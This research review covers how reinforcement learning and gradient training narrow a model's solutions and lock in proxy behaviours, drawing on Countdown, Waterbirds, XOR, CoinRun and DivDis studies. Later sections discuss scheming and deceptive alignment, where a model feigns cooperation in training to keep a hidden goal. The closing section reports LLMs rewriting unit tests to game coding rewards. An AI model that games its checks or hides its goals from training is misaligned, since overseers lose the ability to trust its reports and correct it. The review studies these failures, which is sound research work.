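Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in an answer where RLVR loses alternatives. They used Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that also appears in ModeBench, because a program can list every solution. They grouped the solutions by their first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one group starts with "4 ×" and contains both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. The chance of solving a problem through a particular group is

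P(start in the group) × P(finish correctly | start in the group)

so a solution can disappear because either factor falls.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, its *solution coverage* fell from 33.7% at step 50 to 11.1% at step 275, a relative drop of 67%. Solution coverage is the average share of a problem's solutions that turn up in 320 attempts. Over the same period, accuracy per answer rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. Coverage also halved on the 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, so the drop was not limited to problems it had stopped solving. In a public series of GRPO checkpoints, coverage fell by 43%.

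The 67% figure compares the final model with the peak. The original model covered only 9.7% of solutions, largely because fewer than 3% of its answers had the right format. Training first made many solutions available and then dropped most of them.

To find where the loss occurred, Zhou and Li compared the probability of the same correct solutions under an early and a late model. In the PPO run, log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first operation and 0.28 after it, a ratio of 16. This ratio overstates how concentrated the loss is, because the opening is only a couple of tokens long. In total, log-probability fell by 8.5 nats before the first operation and 3.1 after it, so the opening accounts for about three-quarters of the loss.

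A more direct test gave the model the first number and operation of a correct solution from a chosen group. At step 275, the model completed such a solution 21.2% of the time with this opening and 1.8% of the time without it. Part of the increase is automatic, because the opening forces the model into the group. But only about 7% of the possible continuations reach the target, and the step-50 model succeeded 11.3% of the time with the same openings. The model had therefore become better at completing these solutions, although it had almost stopped starting them on its own.

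Supplying the opening worked best for groups that had once been common. Zhou and Li found 28 groups that the model had started at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given the opening, the late model completed 53% of them. It completed only 9% of a broader set of 276 groups that it never started on its own. This difference matters when training finds the proxy first, because the intended behaviour may never have been common.

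The same pattern appears in ordinary mathematics problems, though the evidence is weaker. Zhou and Li gave an RL-trained 7B model first calculations that the original model had used but the trained one never produced in 64 attempts. The trained model then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on the harder MATH500. It could have returned to its usual method after the first calculation, so these rates do not establish that it could carry out the old method from start to finish.

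### Recovering variety from the trained model

If the model still has the skills, changing how it starts should bring back some of the lost solutions. Zhou and Li compared several ways to do this on 100 problems, with 64 answers to each.

| Change to the step-275 model | Accuracy per answer | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
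| Raise the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Average layers 20–28 with those from step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Draw half the answers from the step-50 model | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging the late layers with an earlier checkpoint raised coverage from the late model's 11.1% to about 15.2%, a relative increase of 37%, without reducing accuracy. Most of the solutions lost in training were still missing. Drawing half the answers from the earlier model recovered more of them, but those answers had that model's low accuracy.

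Asking for another method barely helped in Countdown, but prompting has worked much better in creative writing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for five responses, each with a probability. They tested this on Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each training stage, and measured how much its poems differed in meaning. The original model scored 45.4%. After training on human preferences, it scored 10.8% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with the five-response prompt, which means that much of the missing variety was still in the weights.

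Zhang and colleagues trace the loss to the people who rate answers, who tend to prefer familiar text. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where π_ref(y) is the original model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, raters favour the more common one. If the strength of this preference, α, equals the weight of the KL penalty, β, training turns original odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1 despite the penalty. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6 from 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers. A program that checks answers has no such preference, so this explanation does not apply to RLVR.

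The method may not depend on the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers in one prompt worked about as well or better. Both prompts make the model write several answers in one response, so each answer can depend on the earlier ones. Separate samples are drawn independently, and drawing more of them recovered few extra modes from frontier models on ModeBench.

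It is still unclear whether prompting can restore a lost solution method. Poems can differ in theme without requiring different skills. Model size may also explain part of the contrast with Countdown, where the model had only three billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

### How an easy feature can block a harder one

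A hint cannot bring back a behaviour if the network never learned the features that behaviour needs. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, where researchers can control which features predict the right answer.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses one reason a network may never learn a feature, using a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). A classifier with two classes usually minimises the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is large when the network is confidently right. An example's learning signal is proportional to

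1 / (1 + e^m)

Under logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin m, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct class, has size 1/(1 + e^m). This is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.0067 once an easy feature has pushed m up to 5. A harder feature in the same image then gets about 75 times less signal, even if it predicts the class just as well. Policy-gradient training stalls in a similar way once the proxy earns full reward in every sample.

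The paper's theorem covers the simplified case of a very wide network that behaves almost linearly in its weights and learns two partly coupled features. In this case, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This limits how confident the network can become from the stronger feature alone, which leaves some error that it can reduce by learning the weaker one.

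In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found an extreme version of the effect. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and randomly swapping the bottom half did not change their answers. Yet a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

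In a synthetic dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature, and their accuracy on new data stopped at about 95%. But they got 98% to almost 100% of the training examples right, probably by memorising the examples that the simple feature got wrong. The intended behaviour therefore had a much smaller advantage over the proxy during training than on new data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes such memorisation as a general risk with large networks.

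Shah and colleagues also trained several networks independently and combined their predictions, but these still did not depend on the complex features. Training more networks does not provide useful diversity if the same bias leads them all to the same proxy. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues instead trained each new model on features that the earlier ones had not used. Together, the models were significantly more robust to random noise in the images.

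### Features that are present but underused

A network that ignores a feature may still compute it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A network trained on it was 73.8% accurate on its worst group, the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate. When every training background matched, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%.

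On plain grey backgrounds, both networks scored about 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on such images. They had the features to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on their predictions. However, all these networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may have supplied the bird features before the shortcut appeared.

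Kirichenko and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top predicted the class perfectly, the networks got 0% right in the worst group, where the halves conflicted. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal features to identify the bottom half. It succeeded when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck. When the halves conflicted in 1% of the training images, the classifier worked for all three types of bottom image. The intended feature was poorly represented only when the shortcut was perfect and much simpler than that feature.

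This suggests a repair that takes little computation, which Kirichenko and colleagues call *deep feature reweighting*. They retrain only the network's last layer, on a small set of images in which the background does not predict the bird. On standard benchmarks, the method matched or beat others that need more computation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later tested it on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to shortcuts.

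The repair needs images that separate the bird from the background. Keeping a second network would still require such images, to find out which network relied on the bird.

### What the XOR proof establishes

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, use a simple model to prove how a shortcut delays learning of the intended feature. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two values differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR), and neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise. The shortcut is easier to learn than XOR because the network only has to read one value instead of combining two.

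The theorem covers a two-layer network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh examples at every step. It assumes a wide enough network, small starting weights, large batches, and a share of counterexamples, λ, that shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows. After roughly log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. Without the shortcut, the network can learn XOR in about the same number of steps.

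The model learns the shortcut faster at first because the early updates toward it are much larger. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, the learning signal for XOR shrinks, much as in gradient starvation.

The theorem covers only that number of steps, so it proves a delay, not a permanent loss. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated inputs with 100 values and kept a large enough share of counterexamples, the network learned XOR. The shortcut took over first, then the counterexamples weakened it. From about step 500, several neurons learned XOR, while others kept the shortcut.

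For a single idealised neuron, they also derive how long XOR needs to catch up once the shortcut has settled:

τ = ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

Here w₀ is the initial strength of the XOR feature, and τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If w₀ is 0.01, τ is about 13 when 10% of examples are counterexamples, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. The intended feature stays learnable in this model, but learning it takes a long time when its advantage over the proxy is small.

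The fresh examples probably help, because the network cannot memorise counterexamples that it sees only once. A network trained on a fixed dataset for many passes could memorise the counterexamples, which would remove the remaining pressure to learn XOR.

### Whether the network can still learn the intended behaviour

There is some support for the optimistic view that a large network can reach a good solution from almost anywhere, so that learning a proxy early does little lasting harm. Mei and colleagues proved that exact softmax gradients reach the best action from any starting point. Researchers have also found that they can usually join two separately trained networks by a simple path through weight space along which the loss stays low, a property known as *mode connectivity*. However, a proxy can have a low loss too, so a low loss does not imply the intended behaviour.

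In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied image networks that rely on different cues. They showed that two networks use different mechanisms if the loss rises along the straight line between them. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to stop a network from relying on a misleading cue. This is evidence that proxies can be hard to remove, but not that the network has lost the ability to learn the intended feature. In the XOR simulations, the network learned the intended feature and kept the shortcut.

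Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found a more general loss in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Networks trained on long sequences of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Randomly reinitializing a small share of little-used units throughout training prevented the decline. This also preserves diversity, but among a network's units rather than its solutions. The experiments also used a long sequence of changing tasks, not a single run in which one proxy dominates.

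The evidence from language models is mixed. Petrenko and colleagues' GRPO models learned a second task less well after losing entropy on the first, though the entropy loss may not be the cause. Barzdukas and colleagues could still train their model towards a behaviour it had mostly stopped showing. Kumar and colleagues' fractured picture networks are only indirect evidence.

The evidence therefore supports slower learning better than a permanent inability to learn. A direct test would be to train a network dominated by a proxy and an earlier checkpoint from the same run on data that favours the intended behaviour, then count the steps each needs to learn that behaviour.

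### What a saved checkpoint achieves

A checkpoint is a cheap safeguard against all these losses, because it preserves the earlier weights exactly. It helps only if the useful behaviour or features existed when someone saved it. In Zhou and Li's PPO run, the best moment came early:

| Step | Accuracy per answer | Solution coverage | Step-50 solutions still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5% | 18.9% | – |
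| 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% | 100% |
| 75 | 12.9% | 28.3% | 72% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% | 48% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% | 31% |

Someone who tracked only accuracy would have kept the model from step 150, which had lost about half of the solutions it found at step 50. The model with the broadest range of solutions answered only 5% of questions correctly, so it was a poor replacement for the final model.

Restarting from a broad checkpoint with the same training is likely to narrow the model again. Zhou and Li taught a model up to four solutions per puzzle by imitation, which gave it 70.9% coverage, and then trained it with GRPO for 500 steps. By the last 100 updates, its average entropy had fallen to 0.085 nats. This fits the finding in *EliteReplay* that GRPO removed the variety gained from imitating an archive.

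Narrowing is not inevitable. Zhou and Li also tested OLMo 3, an open 7B model, after each stage of its training. Its accuracy rose from 44.7% after imitation to 61.3% after RLVR, while the variety of its first calculations barely changed. Its training differed from the other runs in many ways, so it is unclear why the variety did not narrow.

Designers who return to an earlier checkpoint will only get the old model back unless they change the training, such as the reward, the examples or the use of replay. If they do change it, the late model may be the better starting point, provided it still has the necessary skills. In Countdown, the late model finished solutions from supplied openings almost twice as often as the step-50 model. Going back makes more sense if the late model has lost the features it needs or learns poorly.

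A checkpoint can also supply examples for replay or forward KL while training continues, so the model can keep the alternatives as it improves. On SQL questions, EliteReplay raised accuracy while keeping most of the starting model's strategies, whereas mixing old and late answers in Countdown increased coverage but lowered accuracy. The tasks are too different to measure how much better preserving diversity throughout training is.

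## When proxy and intended behaviour earn the same reward

Replay and archives can store a second behaviour, but someone still has to tell it apart from the proxy and decide which one to use. They can't do either from the training score when both behaviours earn the same reward.

Two behaviours that earn the same reward sometimes still produce different outputs. In AmbiQT, for example, each reading of a question leads to a different database query. CoinRun is harder because the intended and proxy behaviours can look identical on the training levels, in which case a program could not detect that there were two behaviours to store.

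### Why the training cases cannot separate them

If two policies choose the same actions in every training situation, anything calculated from those actions is the same for both. They earn the same reward, the niching distance between them is zero, and MAP-Elites puts them in the same cell. Adding more training levels of the same kind would not distinguish them.

The same problem arises when the match is only approximate. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the *ε-optimal set* as all classifiers whose average loss on the training distribution is at most ε. If the loss is the error rate and ε is 1%, any two classifiers in the set can differ on at most 2% of examples, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. Testing them on held-out data from the same source also hardly separates them.

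This argument applies to outputs, but the networks may still work differently inside. Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers on images that combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, then mapped which pixels influenced each one. Both gave the same training image the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew the vehicle mattered could have chosen between them without any new images. Similar maps were less conclusive in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the end wall influenced the network's estimate of future reward at least as much as the coin did, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered too.

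### A classifier with two cues

A classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. In training, every water bird appears on water and every land bird on land. Four simple rules fit these images perfectly:

| Answer "water bird" if | Training accuracy | Water bird on land | Land bird on water |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background is water | 100% | Wrong | Wrong |
| The bird has a water bird's shape | 100% | Right | Right |
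| Both are true | 100% | Wrong | Right |
| Either is true | 100% | Right | Wrong |

An archive that describes classifiers by their training answers would keep only one of the four. Adding a feature such as confidence to the descriptor creates more cells, but background classifiers with different confidence levels could fill them all.

Training many classifiers independently may not help either. Let the background cue be +3 for water and −3 for land, and the shape cue +1 or −1, so the background is the stronger signal. The classifier calculates

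score = w_b × background + w_s × shape

and answers "water bird" if the score is positive. On every training image, the margin in favour of the right answer is 3w_b + w_s. Gradient descent on the logistic loss therefore raises w_b three times as fast as w_s. Starting from zero, the weights reach 1.5 and 0.5 when the margin is 5. A land bird on water then scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, and the classifier calls it a water bird.

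Weights of w_s = 3.5 and w_b = 0.5 give the same margin of 5 on every training image but classify both unfamiliar combinations correctly. If w_b starts at zero, training reaches a shape-based classifier like this at a margin of 5 only if w_s starts above 2.2. A hundred runs from small random weights would therefore all produce background classifiers. This is a simple case of the simplicity bias that makes ordinary ensembles fail.

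Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with a maze agent. They trained it to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward had not distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour came from the agent's own learning tendencies.

### Whether training leaves a tied goal alone

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examines an argument that a proxy goal can become permanent. The argument concerns models that know they are in training, have a goal that extends beyond the current task, and seek high reward so that training will not change that goal. According to the *crystallization hypothesis*, such a model's goals basically stop changing.

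In this argument, the model consists of a "goal slot" and the machinery that pursues whatever goal is in it. Once the model is aiming for reward, even as a means to something else, a different goal could only make it pursue reward less well, so training improves the machinery and doesn't change the goal. In a looser version, the goal can change, but much less than it otherwise would have.

Carlsmith doubts the strict version because goals and skills may not be separable. In Carlsmith's example, an altruist stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for good causes, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. The altruist would probably come to love well-stacked bricks, since the habits that make someone good at a task also affect what they care about. Scheming may also reduce a model's reward, because the model spends effort reasoning about its training.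 In that case the tie is not exact, and training could favour a model that simply wants the reward.

Carlsmith reports a further problem that Katja Grace raised. If many goals would lead a model to seek reward in training, the reward does not prevent the model from switching between them. Its goal could change from paperclips to staples without any loss of performance.

The bird classifier shows how a tied solution can change even without scheming. Designers often add *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 12.5 for the shape classifier, with weights 0.5 and 3.5, but only 2.5 for the background classifier, with weights 1.5 and 0.5. Continued training would therefore push the shape classifier towards using the background, while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. An archived copy of the shape classifier would avoid this change because its weights would stay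 fixed.

### Whether the model understands the objective before it has goals

Preserving alternatives would matter less if models usually learned the intended goal before a proxy. David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that they do. *Deceptive alignment* means that a model cooperates in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Wheaton argues that this requires a model that pursues goals, cares about the long term, understands the training objective, and knows that it is in training.

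The order in which these properties develop is crucial. Pretraining on text teaches a language model what it means to follow instructions or respect ethical norms. If the model has no long-term goal yet, fine-tuning can attach its behaviour to these existing concepts, without the need for a separate proxy goal. The danger arises when the model acquires a long-term proxy goal before it learns what its training rewards. It could then imitate the intended behaviour and hide the difference that training would need to correct it. Wheaton considers the dangerous orders unlikely, partly because long-term goals and awareness of being in training are very unlikely to arise during pretraining.

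This argument holds only if the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour on some training examples. Otherwise, a model that understands the objective early earns no more reward for pursuing it than for pursuing the proxy. A model can also understand an objective without adopting it, just as the Waterbirds networks had features for recognising the bird but relied mainly on the background.

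A model that learns the intended goal early might not keep it. As it gets better at planning, other long-term goals could come to earn the same reward, and regularisation could favour one of them. But the model's existing goal produces the behaviour that training reinforces, which should strengthen that goal. Both arguments are conceptual and do not establish how strong either effect would be in a real model.

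### Training classifiers to disagree

*DivDis*, a method from Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, called *heads*, each of which is a separate classifier. All the heads must fit the labelled training data, but the method pushes them to give different answers on a second, unlabelled set of images. It then uses a few labels to choose one of the heads.

The loss is

Σ L_train(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

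L_train is the ordinary training loss of each head. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images, which measures how well one head's answers predict the other's. L_reg compares each head's mix of answers with an expected mix, to keep the head from giving nearly everything the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two additional terms.

Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because simply rewarding disagreement could produce two heads that always make opposite predictions but use the same feature.

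In the bird example, suppose the unlabelled images contain all four combinations of bird and background equally often. Two background heads have a mutual information of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a background head and a shape head have zero. A "both" head and an "either" head have 0.08, but L_reg penalises them because one predicts "water bird" a quarter of the time and the other three-quarters. The loss is therefore lowest when one head uses the background and the other uses the shape.

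Whether the loss favours a shape head over a second background head depends on the unlabelled images. If only 1% of them show a bird on the unusual background, the mutual information between the background head and the shape head is 0.64, barely below the 0.69 for two background heads. If none do, the two values are identical and the loss favours neither.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image showed a bird against its matching background. The table shows accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. Random guessing would get 50%.

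| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.0% |
| Two independently trained networks | 34.8% |
| The better of two independent networks, chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Choosing between independent networks barely helped, presumably because both relied on the background. Unlike those networks, DivDis also had unlabelled images that included birds on unusual backgrounds. So the result supports combining diverse solutions with new data, not diversity alone.

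Few labels were needed. With 4 labelled images from the new distribution, DivDis beat both standard training and deep feature reweighting with 128. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how many randomly chosen labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. With a gap of 50 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, 36 labels are enough for two heads and 54 for twenty. Labelling the images on which the heads disagree most can reduce the number needed, and one label was enough on the images of digits and vehicles.

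DivDis is less reliable at finding difficult features. In a test with four cues that all predicted the label, four heads together reached 99.4% accuracy on the easiest cue, a handwritten digit, but only 53.4% on the hardest, a small photograph. For the photograph, chance was 50% and the upper bound was 68.7%.

The gain was also small for a shortcut in real medical data. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a network can learn to look for the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737.

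### Two versions for reinforcement learning

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to reward functions instead of classifiers:

1. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward.
3. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two possible reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
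4. A person looked at an example of each and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels. The standard agent got it in 59.1%, and a policy that always moved or jumped right got it in 55.5%. A version that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two rewards got it in 65.4%.

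One bit of human feedback therefore made a real difference, but the paper overstates the result by calling the problem solved. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and without the score of an agent trained on the true reward, we can't tell how many of the missed coins it could have reached. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, instead train a single policy to solve the same task in several ways. At the start of each episode, the policy receives a random code z, which stays fixed until the episode ends. A second network, the *discriminator*, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The reward at each step is

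r + α · [return is within ε of the best] · (log q(z | s) − log p(z))

where r is the ordinary reward, α sets the weight of the diversity bonus, q(z | s) is the discriminator's probability for the correct code in state s, and p(z) is the code's probability of being drawn. The bracket is 1 if the whole episode scored nearly as well as the best known policy and 0 otherwise, so the agent earns nothing for being different but bad. With five equally likely codes, the bonus before weighting is 1.61 if the state reveals the code and zero if it says nothing about it.

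In a new environment, the agent tries each code once and keeps the one with the highest return. If an obstacle blocks the shortest path, for example, a slightly longer one may still work. Kumar and colleagues tested this by adding obstacles, pushing on a robot's joint and disabling motors, and report better results than with earlier standard and robust methods.

Their theory covers new environments where the best policy was nearly optimal in the original environment and follows the same paths in both. A coin-seeking policy fails the second condition because it takes a different path when the coin moves. In the original CoinRun levels, no states would let the discriminator tell coin-seeking from running right, so the bonus would mostly reward different ways of running right. Even if one code did produce coin-seeking, the agent would need the true reward in the new levels to select it.

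### Varying the training situations

Langosco and colleagues made a CoinRun agent much less likely to run past the coin by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000. More randomisation helped further.

The original agent had already trained with an entropy bonus and on levels with many different layouts. It still learned the proxy, because neither measure separated the coin from the right-hand end of the level.

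A small amount of variation in training is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on a proxy. When the cheese was always in the top right corner of a maze, the agent learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

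The relevant variation can be in episode length rather than the position of a goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters, using shields for protection. In episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. An agent trained on these short episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Episodes of 100 steps also included a period without monsters, and agents trained on them behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

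Variation can also make a shortcut worse. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and another instruction filmed from a second viewpoint. The robot learned to choose its action by the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. They use a simple model of two separate datasets to explain this. The strength of the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

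4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and the tasks within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The formula assumes that viewpoint and task vary independently within each dataset.

Adding a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the robot's success rate on new combinations from 0.2 to 0.75, and the robot stopped using the shortcut. In a simulation, however, giving each task its own viewpoint increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but reduced success on new combinations to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly.

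### Searching for the levels that matter

Designers often do not know which situations distinguish a proxy from the intended behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let an algorithm search for them using *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets.

Ordinary training may not correct a proxy that fails on only 0.1% of levels. If the goal is worth 1 point, the agent's average loss is only 0.001. An adversary that can choose the levels will choose only those where the proxy fails, which raises the average loss to 1. *Minimax regret* training minimises the loss under this worst choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy is within ε of the minimax optimum, its average return after deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any mix of levels that were available to the adversary.

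In practice, the algorithm stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to create new ones. The experiments compared these methods with ordinary training in three maze games. In two of the games, ordinary training learned the proxy unless the two goals differed in about 10% of levels. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. In the game with cheese in a corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when the goals differed in 1% of levels. ACCEL with exact regret values learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero percentage tested, down to 0.001%.

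Exact regret is rarely available, because it requires knowing the best possible return on each level. In practice, regret is estimated using the best return the agent has achieved on that level. If the agent has never reached the cheese in a maze, its best return is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero and the algorithm does not prioritise that maze for training. This kind of error probably explains why ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, where the agent had to collect keys and open chests.

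The method also fails if no available level distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one. When the original levels included no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The method needs a correct reward on those unusual levels, where designers may be least sure what the reward should be.

### Which kind of diversity does more

When the proxy and the intended behaviour earn the same reward, varying the situations helps more than preserving diverse solutions. In CoinRun, varying the levels was enough without preserving any alternative policy, while no amount of solution diversity on the original levels could have identified the coin as the goal. DivDis and ACE also depended on new situations, although they needed no rewards or labels while generating their alternatives.

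Diverse solutions are most useful when new situations are easy to observe but take a lot of work to score. A designer can use them to choose which cases to label, and a few labels can then replace a much larger training set. They might also improve regret estimates, since a preserved policy that reaches the cheese would reveal that the main agent is missing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a separate policy estimates the best possible return.

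With either approach, designers still have to anticipate what might change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking them after it starts, when its user would prefer video calls. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many functions that fit the training data and asking a person whenever the functions' outputs differ, which could catch such a case after deployment.

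They warn that requiring unanimity may make a system too cautious, and that averaging the functions instead makes the system depend heavily on how plausible each function seemed beforehand. The system could also fail to ask when it should. For example, a hundred classifiers that rely on the background would all label a land bird on water as a water bird, so the system would treat the label as certain and not ask.

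## When the proxy earns more reward than the intended behaviour

New situations and a few labels can decide between two behaviours that earn equal reward. But when the proxy earns more, every update that works as designed moves the policy towards it. In the usual case described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a higher score tends to go with better work early in training. Stronger optimisation then pushes the policy into producing unusual outputs, for which the score is a poor guide to quality.

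### Why diversity only buys time

If we swap the rewards in the earlier population of 20, so that the proxy earns 1.0 and the intended behaviour 0.9, fitness sharing holds the intended behaviour at about 47% of the population for as long as sharing stays on. MAP-Elites would keep it in its own cell indefinitely. But anyone who picks the final system by score will still pick the proxy. To pick the intended behaviour instead, they must already know something that the reward leaves out.

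A KL penalty gives the intended behaviour less protection. If β is 0.02 and the proxy earns 0.1 more reward, an intended behaviour that starts out 20 times as common as the proxy ends up about one-seventh as common.

Under the softmax gradient, a rare behaviour grows slowly even if it earns more reward, which delays a rare proxy. Wider exploration could shorten this delay, because methods that make rare answers more common can also do so for the proxy. For example, dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency would speed up a rare proxy just as it would a rare intended behaviour. This is an inference from the equations, and the experiments below do not test it.

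### Gaming that stopped and came back

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests. The models could alter the tests, although nobody prompted them to.

In roughly the first ten training steps, the models changed the tests in many of their answers. Most of these attempts failed because the model's own program could not pass the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, but the problems were of medium or high difficulty and the models rarely succeeded. They then found a way to game the tests that worked, and did this for most of the rest of training. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

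The table compares the trained models with models that never had access to the tests. The gaming rate comes from new LeetCode problems with editable tests. The other two columns give the share of problems solved when the tests were protected, on LeetCode and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

| Model | Tests during training | Gaming rate | LeetCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
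| Phi-4-mini | Protected | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Editable | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Protected | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Editable | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |

Honest solving nearly vanished on LeetCode problems, the kind used in training, but fell much less on HumanEval. This suggests the models kept most of their programming skill but stopped using it on LeetCode problems. The other models spent all of training on honest solutions, so comparing against them can't establish whether a model lost skill or never gained it.

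Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to gaming because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. To test this, they replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to gaming, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the easy problems, still returned to it. Wu and Tang also capped how many correct programs, out of 256 answers, could influence each update, using caps from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to gaming.

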